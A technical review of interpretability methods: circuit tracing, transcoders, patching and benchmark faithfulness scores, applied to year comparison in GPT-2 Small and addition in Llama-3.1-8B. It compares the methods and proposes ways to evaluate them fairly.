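A traced graph is easier to judge when interventions have already shown how the network does the task. Researchers have compared traced graphs with intervention results for year comparison in GPT-2 Small and addition in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Year comparison in GPT-2 Small

In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored the model by taking the total probability of end years after the start year and subtracting the total probability of the rest. GPT-2 Small scored 81.7%, where 100% would mean that it put all its probability on later years.

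They located the computation by path patching, which changes what a component sends along chosen connections only. The replacement activations came from prompts whose start year ended in 01. Almost any end year is valid after 1701, so a component that normally enforces the cutoff at 32 will now enforce it at 01.

Attention heads in layers 5–9 bring the start year to the last token, where the MLPs in layers 8–11 make the comparison. The layer 9 and 10 MLPs promote the years after the start year, and the layer 11 MLP promotes roughly the next 50. The layer 8 MLP works mainly through the later MLPs. When only this circuit received the real prompt and the rest of the model received the 01 prompt, the score was still 72.7%. Swapping the two prompts lowered it to −36.6%.

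Most of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 block hardly affected the score. None of the important ones could make the comparison alone, because a neuron's activation only scales the vector it writes and can't move the cutoff from 32 to 57 when the start year changes. Several neurons together can move it. Suppose one neuron promotes years above 30 and is most active for start years in the twenties, while another promotes years above 60 and is most active for start years in the fifties. Their combined cutoff rises with the start year. Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the top ten neurons and got a rough greater-than operation.

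The interpretability company Goodfire later traced the same task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features for each of the model's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. The transcoder had a token accuracy of 59%, with about 79 features active per token. The researchers traced only one prompt, about a war that began in 1711, and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. They then ran the prompt with about 100 different start years and calculated how much each feature promoted every possible end year.

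The graph matches the known circuit in outline. Many features lead from the last digits of "1711" to the last token, and the most influential ones promote large numbers. One of them promotes two-digit year endings above about 15 and suppresses lower ones. In ordinary text, it is active just before the largest number in a series, including series of prices and percentages. The individual features vary much more than this outline suggests.

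| Feature | Start years for which it is active | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Nearly all | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| Narrow comparison | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| Single year | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | The same low range |
| Parity | Odd years | Even years |
| Next digit | Mostly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 |

The parity feature was new, and it ranked sixth of 146 features by its effect on the answer 20. In ordinary text it is also active on the "or" in "right or wrong", so Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. Another new feature promotes multiples of five and suppresses their neighbours. Neither has a clear counterpart among the neurons that Hanna and colleagues described. This may be because their score doesn't change when probability moves from 19 to 20, since both years come after 11. A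 parity neuron could therefore be quite active in GPT-2 and still look unimportant by this measure, but it would show up in a ranking based on individual answers.

The features for start years 6–14 and for 11 alone look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a comparison. This may partly result from selecting features on one prompt. In a graph for 1711, a feature active only for 11 can rank near the top, but one active only for start years in the forties can't appear. Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons on prompts with start years from 02 to 98, which favours neurons that matter across the range. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from several prompts might remove some distracting features and give a cleaner circuit.

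However, the choice of prompt can't explain why a feature for a single start year exists. That probably has more to do with training the transcoder for sparsity, which favours specialised features.

The comparison is also uneven in another way. In Goodfire's calculation, a feature's contribution to the score of end year y is

activation × (sum of its decoder vectors) · (output vector for y).

Only a feature's activation depends on the start year, so its cutoff is fixed, as a neuron's is. The large-number feature promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. Hanna and colleagues saw a comparison only after adding neurons together, but Goodfire plotted its features one at a time. A fairer test would add up the contributions of features selected on many prompts and check whether the combined cutoff follows the start year.

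### Addition features in Llama-3.1-8B

In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in layer 18 by checking which neurons write into the DAS subspace for the total. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) later applied the same rule and 0.4 threshold to the decoder vectors of transcoder features. This selected 48 of the 32,768 features in one transcoder, 87 of 131,072 in another, and 50 of 262,144 in a third. The selected features had the same periods as the neurons.

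Of the 87 features, 63 each had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to that of a single neuron (1 would mean the same direction). These features also responded to mostly the same sums as their neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78 over all pairs of operands from 1 to 99. The other 24 were less similar to any one neuron, especially in their encoders, and only 10 of them were active on sums. Shabalin and Piotrowski could predict the activity of those 10 from the addition neurons, but only by using all 28.

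They then subtracted the features' contributions from the output of the real MLP block.

| What they removed | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 near-copies of neurons | 75.2% |
| Twice the contribution of the 63, which reverses its sign | 43.7% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

The paper's main text says the near-copies alone caused the drop to 30.6%, but the results in the appendix show that the drop required all 87 features.

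These effects are not additive. Removing the 63 near-copies causes a drop of 19 percentage points and removing the other 24 causes almost none, but removing both groups causes a drop of 64. About 45 points of that drop therefore appear only when both groups are gone. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete transcoder training, because removing them had no noticeable effect even at four times their normal contribution. But components that compensate for each other would produce the same pattern.

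Removing features that contribute to the right answer can also leave accuracy unchanged. In an invented example, the right answer leads its nearest rival by 4 logits, of which the 63 features contribute 3.5 and the 24 contribute 0.9. Removing the 63 reduces the lead to 0.5, removing the 24 reduces it to 3.1, and subtracting four times the contribution of the 24 reduces it to 0.4. The model still gets the sum right in all three cases. Removing both groups makes the lead −0.4, and the model gets the sum wrong.

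This can't be the whole explanation, though. If contributions simply added up, every sum that fails only when both groups are removed would also fail when the sign of the 63 is reversed, and accuracy in the sign-reversal test would have been at most about 31%. It was 43.7%, so the later layers probably respond nonlinearly to the two removals.

The 24 features seem to be artefacts in the sense that they result from how the transcoder divides up the neurons' output. Their activity is a mixture of the same 28 neurons' activity, so they don't seem to correspond to separate parts of the network. But they also seem to carry some of the output that the model uses. A researcher who dropped them from a graph as noise would be left with features whose removal explains less than a third of the damage. Only the 10 that are active on sums can contribute, so it should be easy to find out which of them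 matter. One could remove the 63 together with a few of the 10 at a time and measure the logit difference, using random vectors of the same length in the same subspace as a control.

### How often transcoders copy neurons

The near-copies also occur outside arithmetic. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched the same neuron. Such features were a minority but were active much more often than the rest. The table gives figures for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, counting a cosine similarity above 0.6 as a match.

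| Model | Near-copies, share of features | Near-copies, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 131,072 features | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The result depends on the threshold and the transcoder. With a threshold of 0.7, the near-copies accounted for between 14% and 59% of activations, averaged over the second half of each model's layers. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for nearly every transcoder tested, but never more than 33% in the first third.

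To see whether the other features reflect anything definite in the network, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had learned a close match. In transcoders with about 262,000 features, about 12,600 of the 14,200 near-copies (89%) were stable, compared with only about 3% of the remaining features. Increasing the size to a million features raised the number of stable ones to only 22,000. The block has 20,480 neurons, counting each one's positive and negative activations separately.

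Those transcoders kept only the 64 most active features for each token. But with JumpReLU, the activation function Ameisen and colleagues use, about 67,000 features were stable and only about 13,000 were near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain this large group of stable features, so their data don't show that all features except copied neurons are arbitrary.

They also compared how the transcoder and the real block respond to small changes in their input. For the same layer, the similarity between the two responses was about 0.3. The near-copies alone reached the same value, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. This supports using neurons for circuits, but the comparison covers only small changes, not the removal of whole features.

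However, transcoders reproduce the block's output more accurately than a similar number of active neurons, and their features keep a consistent meaning over a wider range of activations. They are also much better at isolating specific word pairs such as "social security". For each of 1,500 such pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated each most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, it did for 21.7% of the features and 0.6% of the neurons, and for only 2.6% of the features of an ordinary transcoder without a special training objective.

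A transcoder can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, but the transcoder had features specific to red, each combining two to four neurons.

Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in two cross-layer transcoders, features that write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less. They call this evidence preliminary, but it may help explain why Goodfire's features, which came from a cross-layer transcoder, differed from the neurons found by patching.

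### Three descriptions of the same neuron

The overlap between features and neurons is also relevant to the disagreement about how language models add. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of partial rules, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe rotation, and Lindsey and colleagues describe lookup tables for last digits and approximate sizes. These descriptions can apply to the same neuron, even though they sound like different algorithms.

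If a neuron is active when the total ends in 2, as in 18+4, and promotes 2, 12, 22 and so on, it follows the partial rule "the total leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10". It also fits the rotation account, because totals ending in 2 all lie at 72° on a circle of period 10, and the neuron writes a vector that points there. It also gives the output of a lookup table for ten pairs of last digits, including 8 and 4, 7 and 5, and 6 and 6.

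The accounts differ more in what they imply about groups of neurons. Suppose five neurons have preferred angles θₖ of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, which correspond to totals ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the total is at angle φ and each neuron's activation is cos(φ − θₖ), their combined output is

Σₖ cos(φ − θₖ) × (cos θₖ, sin θₖ) = 2.5 × (cos φ, sin φ).

For a total ending in 3, φ is 108°, and the combined output points in that direction even though no neuron prefers 3. This result depends on activations that vary smoothly and on preferred angles spread around the circle. Separate rules, each for a single digit, would not produce it.

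The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B look more like such a group than like separate rules, because neurons with the same period together point towards the total. Separate rules would need one neuron for every remainder, or 2+5+10+20+50+100 = 187 neurons across the six periods, far more than 28. However, Feucht and colleagues may have missed some neurons with long periods.

A transcoder can make the same group look more like a table. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, features that nearly copied a neuron were typically active only about a third as often as that neuron. If a feature copied the neuron for totals ending in 2 but was active only when the numbers being added ended in 8 and 4, a researcher would reasonably label it as a table entry. This is a milder form of the shattering that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath warn about in their review. But it seems to have been limited in Llama's layer 18, where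 the transcoders' features kept the neurons' periods and 48–87 of them wrote to the subspace. Lindsey and colleagues' lookup features for 36+59 came from a cross-layer transcoder and a different model, either of which could explain the difference.

Not every neuron fits all three descriptions. The neuron Nikankin and colleagues found for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 could belong to a circle of period 100, but then it should also be active for results between 50 and 80. If it isn't, it represents size in some other way, and calling it part of a rotation would be misleading.

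### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Testing a model on new operands can rule out a table of whole sums, but not a table of last digits, because 100 entries cover every possible pair. A better test would be to train a small network without any sums whose last digits are 8 and 4, then test it on those sums. A network that adds by rotation could learn where 8 and 4 lie on the circle from other sums and still answer correctly, while a network with a table of digit pairs would have no entry for them.

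This isn't practical for a pretrained model, but we could use Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix instead. Their formula gives a position for 23.5 as well as for 23 and 24. If the model adds by rotation, patching the position for 23.5 into "23+45=" should produce a total about halfway between 68 and 69 on each circle. If it uses a table with sharp boundaries between digits, the total should be closer to one or the other. The test would be less clear if the table's entries varied smoothly.

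Some patterns of error fit more than one account. GPT-J is usually off by a multiple of 10, which could mean that it represents long periods imprecisely or that the route for approximate size failed. Comparing sums with the same total, such as 18+4 and 16+6, would be more informative. If rotation fails because the angle of the total is imprecise, both sums should be about equally difficult. If a table has a bad entry for 8 and 4, errors should be more common on 18+4 and 28+34 but not on 16+6. If the model uses partial rules, it should make errors wherever the active rules give the right answer too little support, but Nikankin and colleagues found only a slight difference in that support between right and wrong answers.

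Writing the same calculation in different formats shows whether a model reuses its neurons for plain sums elsewhere. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they used attribution patching to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, then ranked those neurons by patching them directly. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50–100 neurons per layer.

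They then looked for calculations that Llama-3-8B got right as code or a word problem but wrong as symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

This shows that the shared neurons can carry the answer in all three formats, but not that they calculate it the same way in each. The patches covered layers from 16 onwards, and a probe could read the answer more than half the time by layer 19. Many of the copied activations may therefore have contained a finished answer, which would correct the output however the model had calculated that answer.

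The neurons' labels are more direct evidence of what the neurons do. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons separately for each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' method. For addition, 53.9% of the neurons received exactly the same set of rule families in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For the other operations, between 20% and 25% did.

An exact match is a strict requirement because one neuron can have several labels. Our neuron for totals ending in 2 would count as both a digit pattern and a remainder rule, and losing either label in one format would break the match. The average overlap between two formats' labels was much higher, at 0.83 for addition on a scale from 0 to 1. But the label families are also broad, so a neuron that tracks the last digit in symbols and parity in code would be labeled a remainder rule in both. Comparing each neuron's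 activity on the same sums across formats would be more informative. Feucht and colleagues did something similar for their 28 neurons, which had much the same periodic patterns for months, weekdays and hours. Those neurons also mattered for wordings that had not been used to find them.

Reuse alone fits all three accounts, since a model can apply a rotation, a set of rules or a table of digits in a new context. It is mainly evidence against the idea that the model has memorised particular strings such as "36+59=95".

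A prompt's wording can also lead a model to use a mechanism that gives the wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the next number should be below 32. The model used the same circuit as before and predicted larger numbers. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, it used other components and repeated 32. They conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and a general understanding of order. The circuit could contain a table of which years come after each start year. These prompts would not reveal such a table, because they only test when the model uses the circuit.

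## Scoring a proposed circuit

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how much of the model's score it preserves, as Hanna and colleagues did with their greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small. There are several ways to calculate this, and a circuit that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

### Faithfulness, necessity and size

Faithfulness measures how much of a network's behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, defines it as

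f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing)).

The metric m is the right answer's logit minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer, and m(nothing) is its value after ablating every component. For example, if m were 4.0 for the full network, −3.0 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit, f would be (3.3 − (−3.0)) / (4.0 − (−3.0)) = 6.3/7.0 = 0.9.

This tests whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks:

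necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full network.

If a model gets 95% of sums right, but only 77% with the random set removed and 20% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (77 − 20)/95 = 0.6.

The whole network is perfectly faithful to itself, so faithfulness means little without the circuit's size. The benchmark therefore takes circuits of many sizes from each search method, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections, and plots their faithfulness. Two scores summarise the curve:

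CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a faithfulness above 1. This improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. If faithfulness were 1.3 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.7 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0 but CMD would be 0.3.

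Large circuits dominate both scores, because half the range of circuit sizes lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to a size of 1% and everything from 2% upwards would still have a CMD of only about 0.014.

### Scores for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues score attribution graphs by how much of the graph runs through features instead of the transcoder's error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that travels from the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer.

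In a made-up example graph, the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its input from tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. With a weight of 1 for the answer and 0.8 for the feature, the completeness score is (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78.

A circuit for the same sum with a faithfulness of 0.9 doesn't necessarily explain the sum better than the graph with a replacement score of 0.6. The complete graph, with its error nodes, reproduces the model's output exactly on its own prompt, so it would have a faithfulness of 1 however bad the transcoder was. A circuit made of the network's own heads and blocks has no error nodes, so it would have a replacement score of 1 even if it contained the wrong blocks. The graph's scores also ignore cancellation. If the answer's 20% came from two errors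 with equal and opposite effects, removing both would leave the answer unchanged.

A better transcoder can raise a graph's scores even though the network stays the same. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base. One with the usual JumpReLU activation used 452 features per token and left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The paper's own version chose the 360 strongest features across all layers and left 27.1% unexplained, and its graphs had higher replacement and completeness scores.

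The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. A transcoder with the same number of features in every layer left more than 40% unexplained in layers 15–19 of 36, compared with about 5–12% in the first few. If Qwen adds in its middle layers, as Llama-3.1-8B seems to, graphs of its sums could lose more than the average to errors.

### Circuit search on MIB's sums

The benchmark's arithmetic prompts ask for the sum or difference of two numbers with up to two digits, in six wordings such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is:". The counterfactual prompt uses two random numbers, such as 42 and 29. Of the benchmark's four models, only Llama-3.1-8B, which got 96% of additions and 88% of subtractions right, has circuit results for arithmetic. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B write one digit at a time, and GPT-2 Small got no additions right.

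Most of the methods are forms of attribution patching. Some average the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

| Method | CPR, addition | CMD, addition | CPR, subtraction | CMD, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, gradient averaged over activations | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Connections, gradient averaged over inputs | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Information flow routes | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
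| Connections, single gradient | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Entries of component outputs, averaged gradient | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Connections, single gradient, mean activations | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Entries of component outputs, single gradient | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Randomly chosen connections scored 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, averaged over the two operations. These are the scores to expect if even a circuit with half the connections recovered none of the model's performance.

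The benchmark builds different circuits for CPR and CMD. For CPR it keeps the connections with the most positive estimated effects, and for CMD those with the largest estimated effects in either direction. This is how the single-gradient method can have a CPR of 0.49 and a CMD of 0.01 on addition, even though CMD can't be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1 for any one series of circuits. The method therefore seems to find the connections that matter, but often gets wrong whether they help or hurt the right answer. Averaging the gradient largely fixes this.

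Information flow routes involve no intervention. The method keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. It does well on CPR, but the resulting circuits match the model poorly, as measured by CMD.

The ranking excludes exact patching of every connection because it would have taken too long on Llama. On the benchmark's name-completion task, exact patching had a higher CPR than the best approximation in GPT-2 Small (2.30 against 1.85) but a lower one in Qwen (1.21 against 1.63). Exact patching tests one connection at a time, so its results may not accurately predict the effect of removing many at once.

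Later methods have raised CPR slightly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an entry that scored 1.04 on Llama's arithmetic, compared with 0.99 for the best earlier method. The entry recalculated each connection's score on resampled training data and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reached 1.09 by correcting for overlap between tokens. If a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information, reducing its attention to one shifts that attention to the other. The gradient is then close to zero for both, although the head depends on at least one of them. The method's CMD scores were about the same as those of the averaged-gradient methods.

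CPRs of 1.09 and 0.99 are both close to 1, so the higher score doesn't mean that the circuit is a better copy. CMD scores on these sums also have almost no room to improve. Circuits below 1% contribute so little to either score that neither shows which method is best at finding a circuit small enough for a person to study.

### Looking for the carry

A separate track of the benchmark compares ways of finding a hypothesised variable. For addition, the variable is the carry from the units column. Researchers swap the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry and report interchange intervention accuracy. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns sparse features like a transcoder but reconstructs the same activation it reads. The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

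| What is swapped | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace trained by DAS | 54% (65%) | 31% (35%) |
| Selected entries of the activation | 47% (58%) | 33% (43%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 38% (55%) | 32% (44%) |
| Selected principal components | 37% (56%) | 32% (44%) |
| The whole activation | 35% (45%) | 29% (35%) |

DAS did best in Llama, and the sparse autoencoder's features did no better than the raw entries. But none of the methods clearly found a carry. Half of the test pairs were random, and in about half of those the two sums had the same carry, so the right answer after the swap was the original one. In the other half of the pairs, the carry always differed. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 25%, not far below Gemma's results.

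Even Llama's scores probably overstate what the methods found. One of the pairs designed to change the carry is 17+75=92 and 11+71=82. Swapping only the carry should change 92 to 82, but copying the tens digit of the total or the complete answer would do the same. When *MIB* used random pairs, in which the carry doesn't determine the output, the swaps failed completely. Dalton's attempts to control a carry in Olmo-3 failed too.

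In the later shared task, a nonlinear version of DAS did no better than ordinary DAS on the carry in Llama, scoring 53%, with 65% at its best layer. It did better than ordinary DAS on a task about the attributes of cities. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may find variables the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues' proof implies.

The benchmark leaves out some of what researchers want to compare on arithmetic. It doesn't score probes or attribution graphs, or test for Fourier features or partial rules. It can measure whether a circuit includes every relevant component only in a small network that has a known circuit and was trained to complete names.

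### Ablations and prompts

The values that researchers substitute for the ablated activations affect how much a circuit has to contain. Zeros remove even information that every sum needs, such as the fact that the next token should be a number. Averages over many additions can preserve that information. Activations from a counterfactual sum preserve everything that sum shares with the original prompt, but they also introduce information about a different total.

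In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits with different replacements. The task was again completing a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 Small. For the last column, they trained constant replacement values to keep the model's output as close as possible to the original.

| How the circuit was found | Mean | Counterfactual | Trained constants |
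|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Removing connections one at a time (ACDC) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradient | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Trained switch for each connection | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The circuit found with trained switches matches the full model almost exactly under counterfactual ablation and least closely under mean ablation. A faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore can't be compared with another study's 0.8 unless both studies used the same ablation.

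The choice of counterfactual sums also affects the score, because patching reveals only the effects of what differs between the prompts. A circuit found on pairs such as 27+64 and 24+64 would score well on similar pairs but could fail when the tens digits change.

Many studies also score a circuit with more connections than their search selected. They search for individual connections, but during evaluation they keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one such connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

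### Different circuits for the same task

A high score also doesn't show that no other circuit would work. In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They used common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others, and ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, as if the models copied common and rare tokens differently.

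Connections that the search found with only one group of tokens usually helped with the other groups too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When several connections can do the same job, small differences between prompts can determine which one the search keeps.

As a control, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests did detect the difference. They did not study sums, but their result suggests that finding different circuits for 18+4 and 36+59 may not mean the model adds them differently.

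Li and Subramani included addition as one of six tasks in five models. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores, then kept those selected for at least half of the prompts. The table gives medians over models and tasks for two search methods: attribution patching with averaged gradients, and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

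| Share of each prompt's circuit that recurs | Averaged gradient | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The addition circuits were clearly necessary by the formula above, but circuits of heads and blocks were hardly specific to their task. With averaged gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits mostly share the same MLP blocks.

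Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred. The model could still use a small group of neurons for every sum. In the smallest model, 10% of the neurons is about 22,900, and 3.9% of those is about 900. A group as small as Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons could recur on every prompt and barely affect the 3.9% figure.

The search method made more difference than the task. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the averaged-gradient circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Overlap also depends on whether researchers compare connections or heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) found little overlap between the connections of two transformers trained on simple proofs, but much more between their most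 important attention heads. Much of the overlap in heads disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random.

### Why wrong answers matter

Any correct method of addition gives the same answers as a model on the sums the model gets right. Column addition, stored answers, partial rules and rotation would all match GPT-J on those sums, so a match doesn't show how GPT-J adds.

The model's mistakes are more informative. Suppose a model answers 81 to 27+64. A circuit for column addition could produce this error by dropping the carry, while a circuit that computes the approximate size and the last digit separately could produce it by underestimating the size. But dropped carries can't explain an answer of 73 to 31+52, which has no carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark used this kind of evidence to argue against failed carries as the explanation for GPT-J's errors.

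The benchmark's faithfulness score can miss cases where the circuit and the model give different answers, because it compares the logits of only two answers. For 27+64 with the counterfactual 42+29, those answers are 91 and 71. If the model answers 81 and the circuit answers 91, the logit of 81 doesn't affect the score.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring separately how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model when the model is right, and how often it gives the same wrong answer when the model is wrong. With mean ablation, the four name circuits in the table above reproduced 97.3–99.5% of GPT-2 Small's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

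Giving errors half the weight during the search raised one method's agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Adding components to the circuit found by hand worked better. Adding 63, each an attention head's output at a particular token position, raised agreement on errors in new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3%. The original circuit evidently left out computations that cause many of the errors.

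Part of the gap arises because a model's wrong answers often win by small margins. If a model scores 81 only slightly higher than 91, almost any ablation could reverse the order. A fair comparison therefore uses correct answers that won by similarly small margins. On a set of difficult science questions, a Llama circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of those with margins similar to the errors'. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so the gap disappeared once margins were matched, but in the name task a large gap remained.

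Llama-3.1-8B makes too few mistakes on the benchmark's arithmetic problems for a good test. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because the model got only 7 of 1,000 test problems wrong when they restricted its answers to a fixed set of numbers. It made 56 errors on subtraction, but only 20 of them could be matched with a correct answer that had a similar margin. The subtraction circuits still scored 0.995 on CPR and 0.004 on CMD.

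Harder sums would supply more errors, such as the off-by-one digits that Wen and colleagues studied in Qwen3-4B. A circuit for that task should predict which digits go wrong and whether they come out too high or too low. Matching the overall error rate would not be enough, since a calculator that occasionally added or subtracted 1 at random could do that too.

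## Designing a fair comparison

Researchers can use faithfulness to compare circuits with each other, but not with probes or attribution graphs. To compare probing, patching and circuit tracing, they need a question they can answer with all three methods, and their choice of question largely determines which method does best.

### One question in a testable form

Activation patching has the advantage in finding where a network computes the units digit of 27+64, because it directly measures the effect of each location in the network. Circuit tracing is better suited to finding what the network computes on the way to 91, because the researcher doesn't have to name the quantity first. Tracing also suits questions about the route from the operands to the answer, since a probe's accuracy gives no information about that route. It makes sense to compare the methods separately on each kind of question,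 because a combined ranking would depend mostly on how many questions of each kind it included.

Methods in a contest need a common output. The most practical choice is a prediction of the network's answer after a specific edit, on sums the researchers haven't used before. For example, the edit could copy one quantity from a run on "31+42=" into a run on "27+64=".

| Quantity copied from 31+42 into 27+64 | Predicted answer |
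|---|---|
| Units digit of the total | 93 |
| Carry | 81 |
| Units digit and carry | 83 |
| Tens digit of the total | 71 |
| The whole total | 73 |

These answers all differ from each other and from 91, so the network's answer helps to identify which quantity the edit changed.

Each method can supply an edit to the model's activations, using a probe's direction, a patched neuron or a traced feature. To compare the methods on where the computation happens, the team using each method would also predict the layers at which its edit works. To compare them on the path the edit's effect takes, each team would predict which components a researcher can hold at their original values without blocking that effect.

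### What to hold equal

Researchers should apply every method to the same trained weights, prompt wording and pairs of sums. *MIB* fixes the counterfactual for every prompt and divides the prompts into training, validation, public test and private test sets. Researchers tune their methods on the public data and upload their results for scoring on the private set. Methods also differ in the prompts they need. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library with six well-tested circuit-search methods. Four require matched pairs of prompts, which provide extra information by showing which difference matters. The other two need only ordinary prompts.

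Discarding wrong answers can also bias the comparison. Gemma-2-2B gets 65% of the benchmark's additions right. If one team needs a correct answer to a single prompt and another needs correct answers to both prompts in a pair, the second team keeps only about 42% of its pairs (0.65², assuming independent errors), and these are probably the easier ones. Filtering the sums once, before any team sees them, avoids this bias.

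Methods can differ in flexibility even when they select the same number of neurons or dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP neuron writes in one fixed direction, so choosing 16 neurons means choosing from a list of directions. To find a 16-dimensional subspace, DAS adjusts 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers. A comparison should therefore state the unit as well as the size, and include controls with the same flexibility. For sets of heads or neurons, it should also set a rule for breaking ties, because Sheng and Fu found that tie-breaking can considerably change the apparent overlap.

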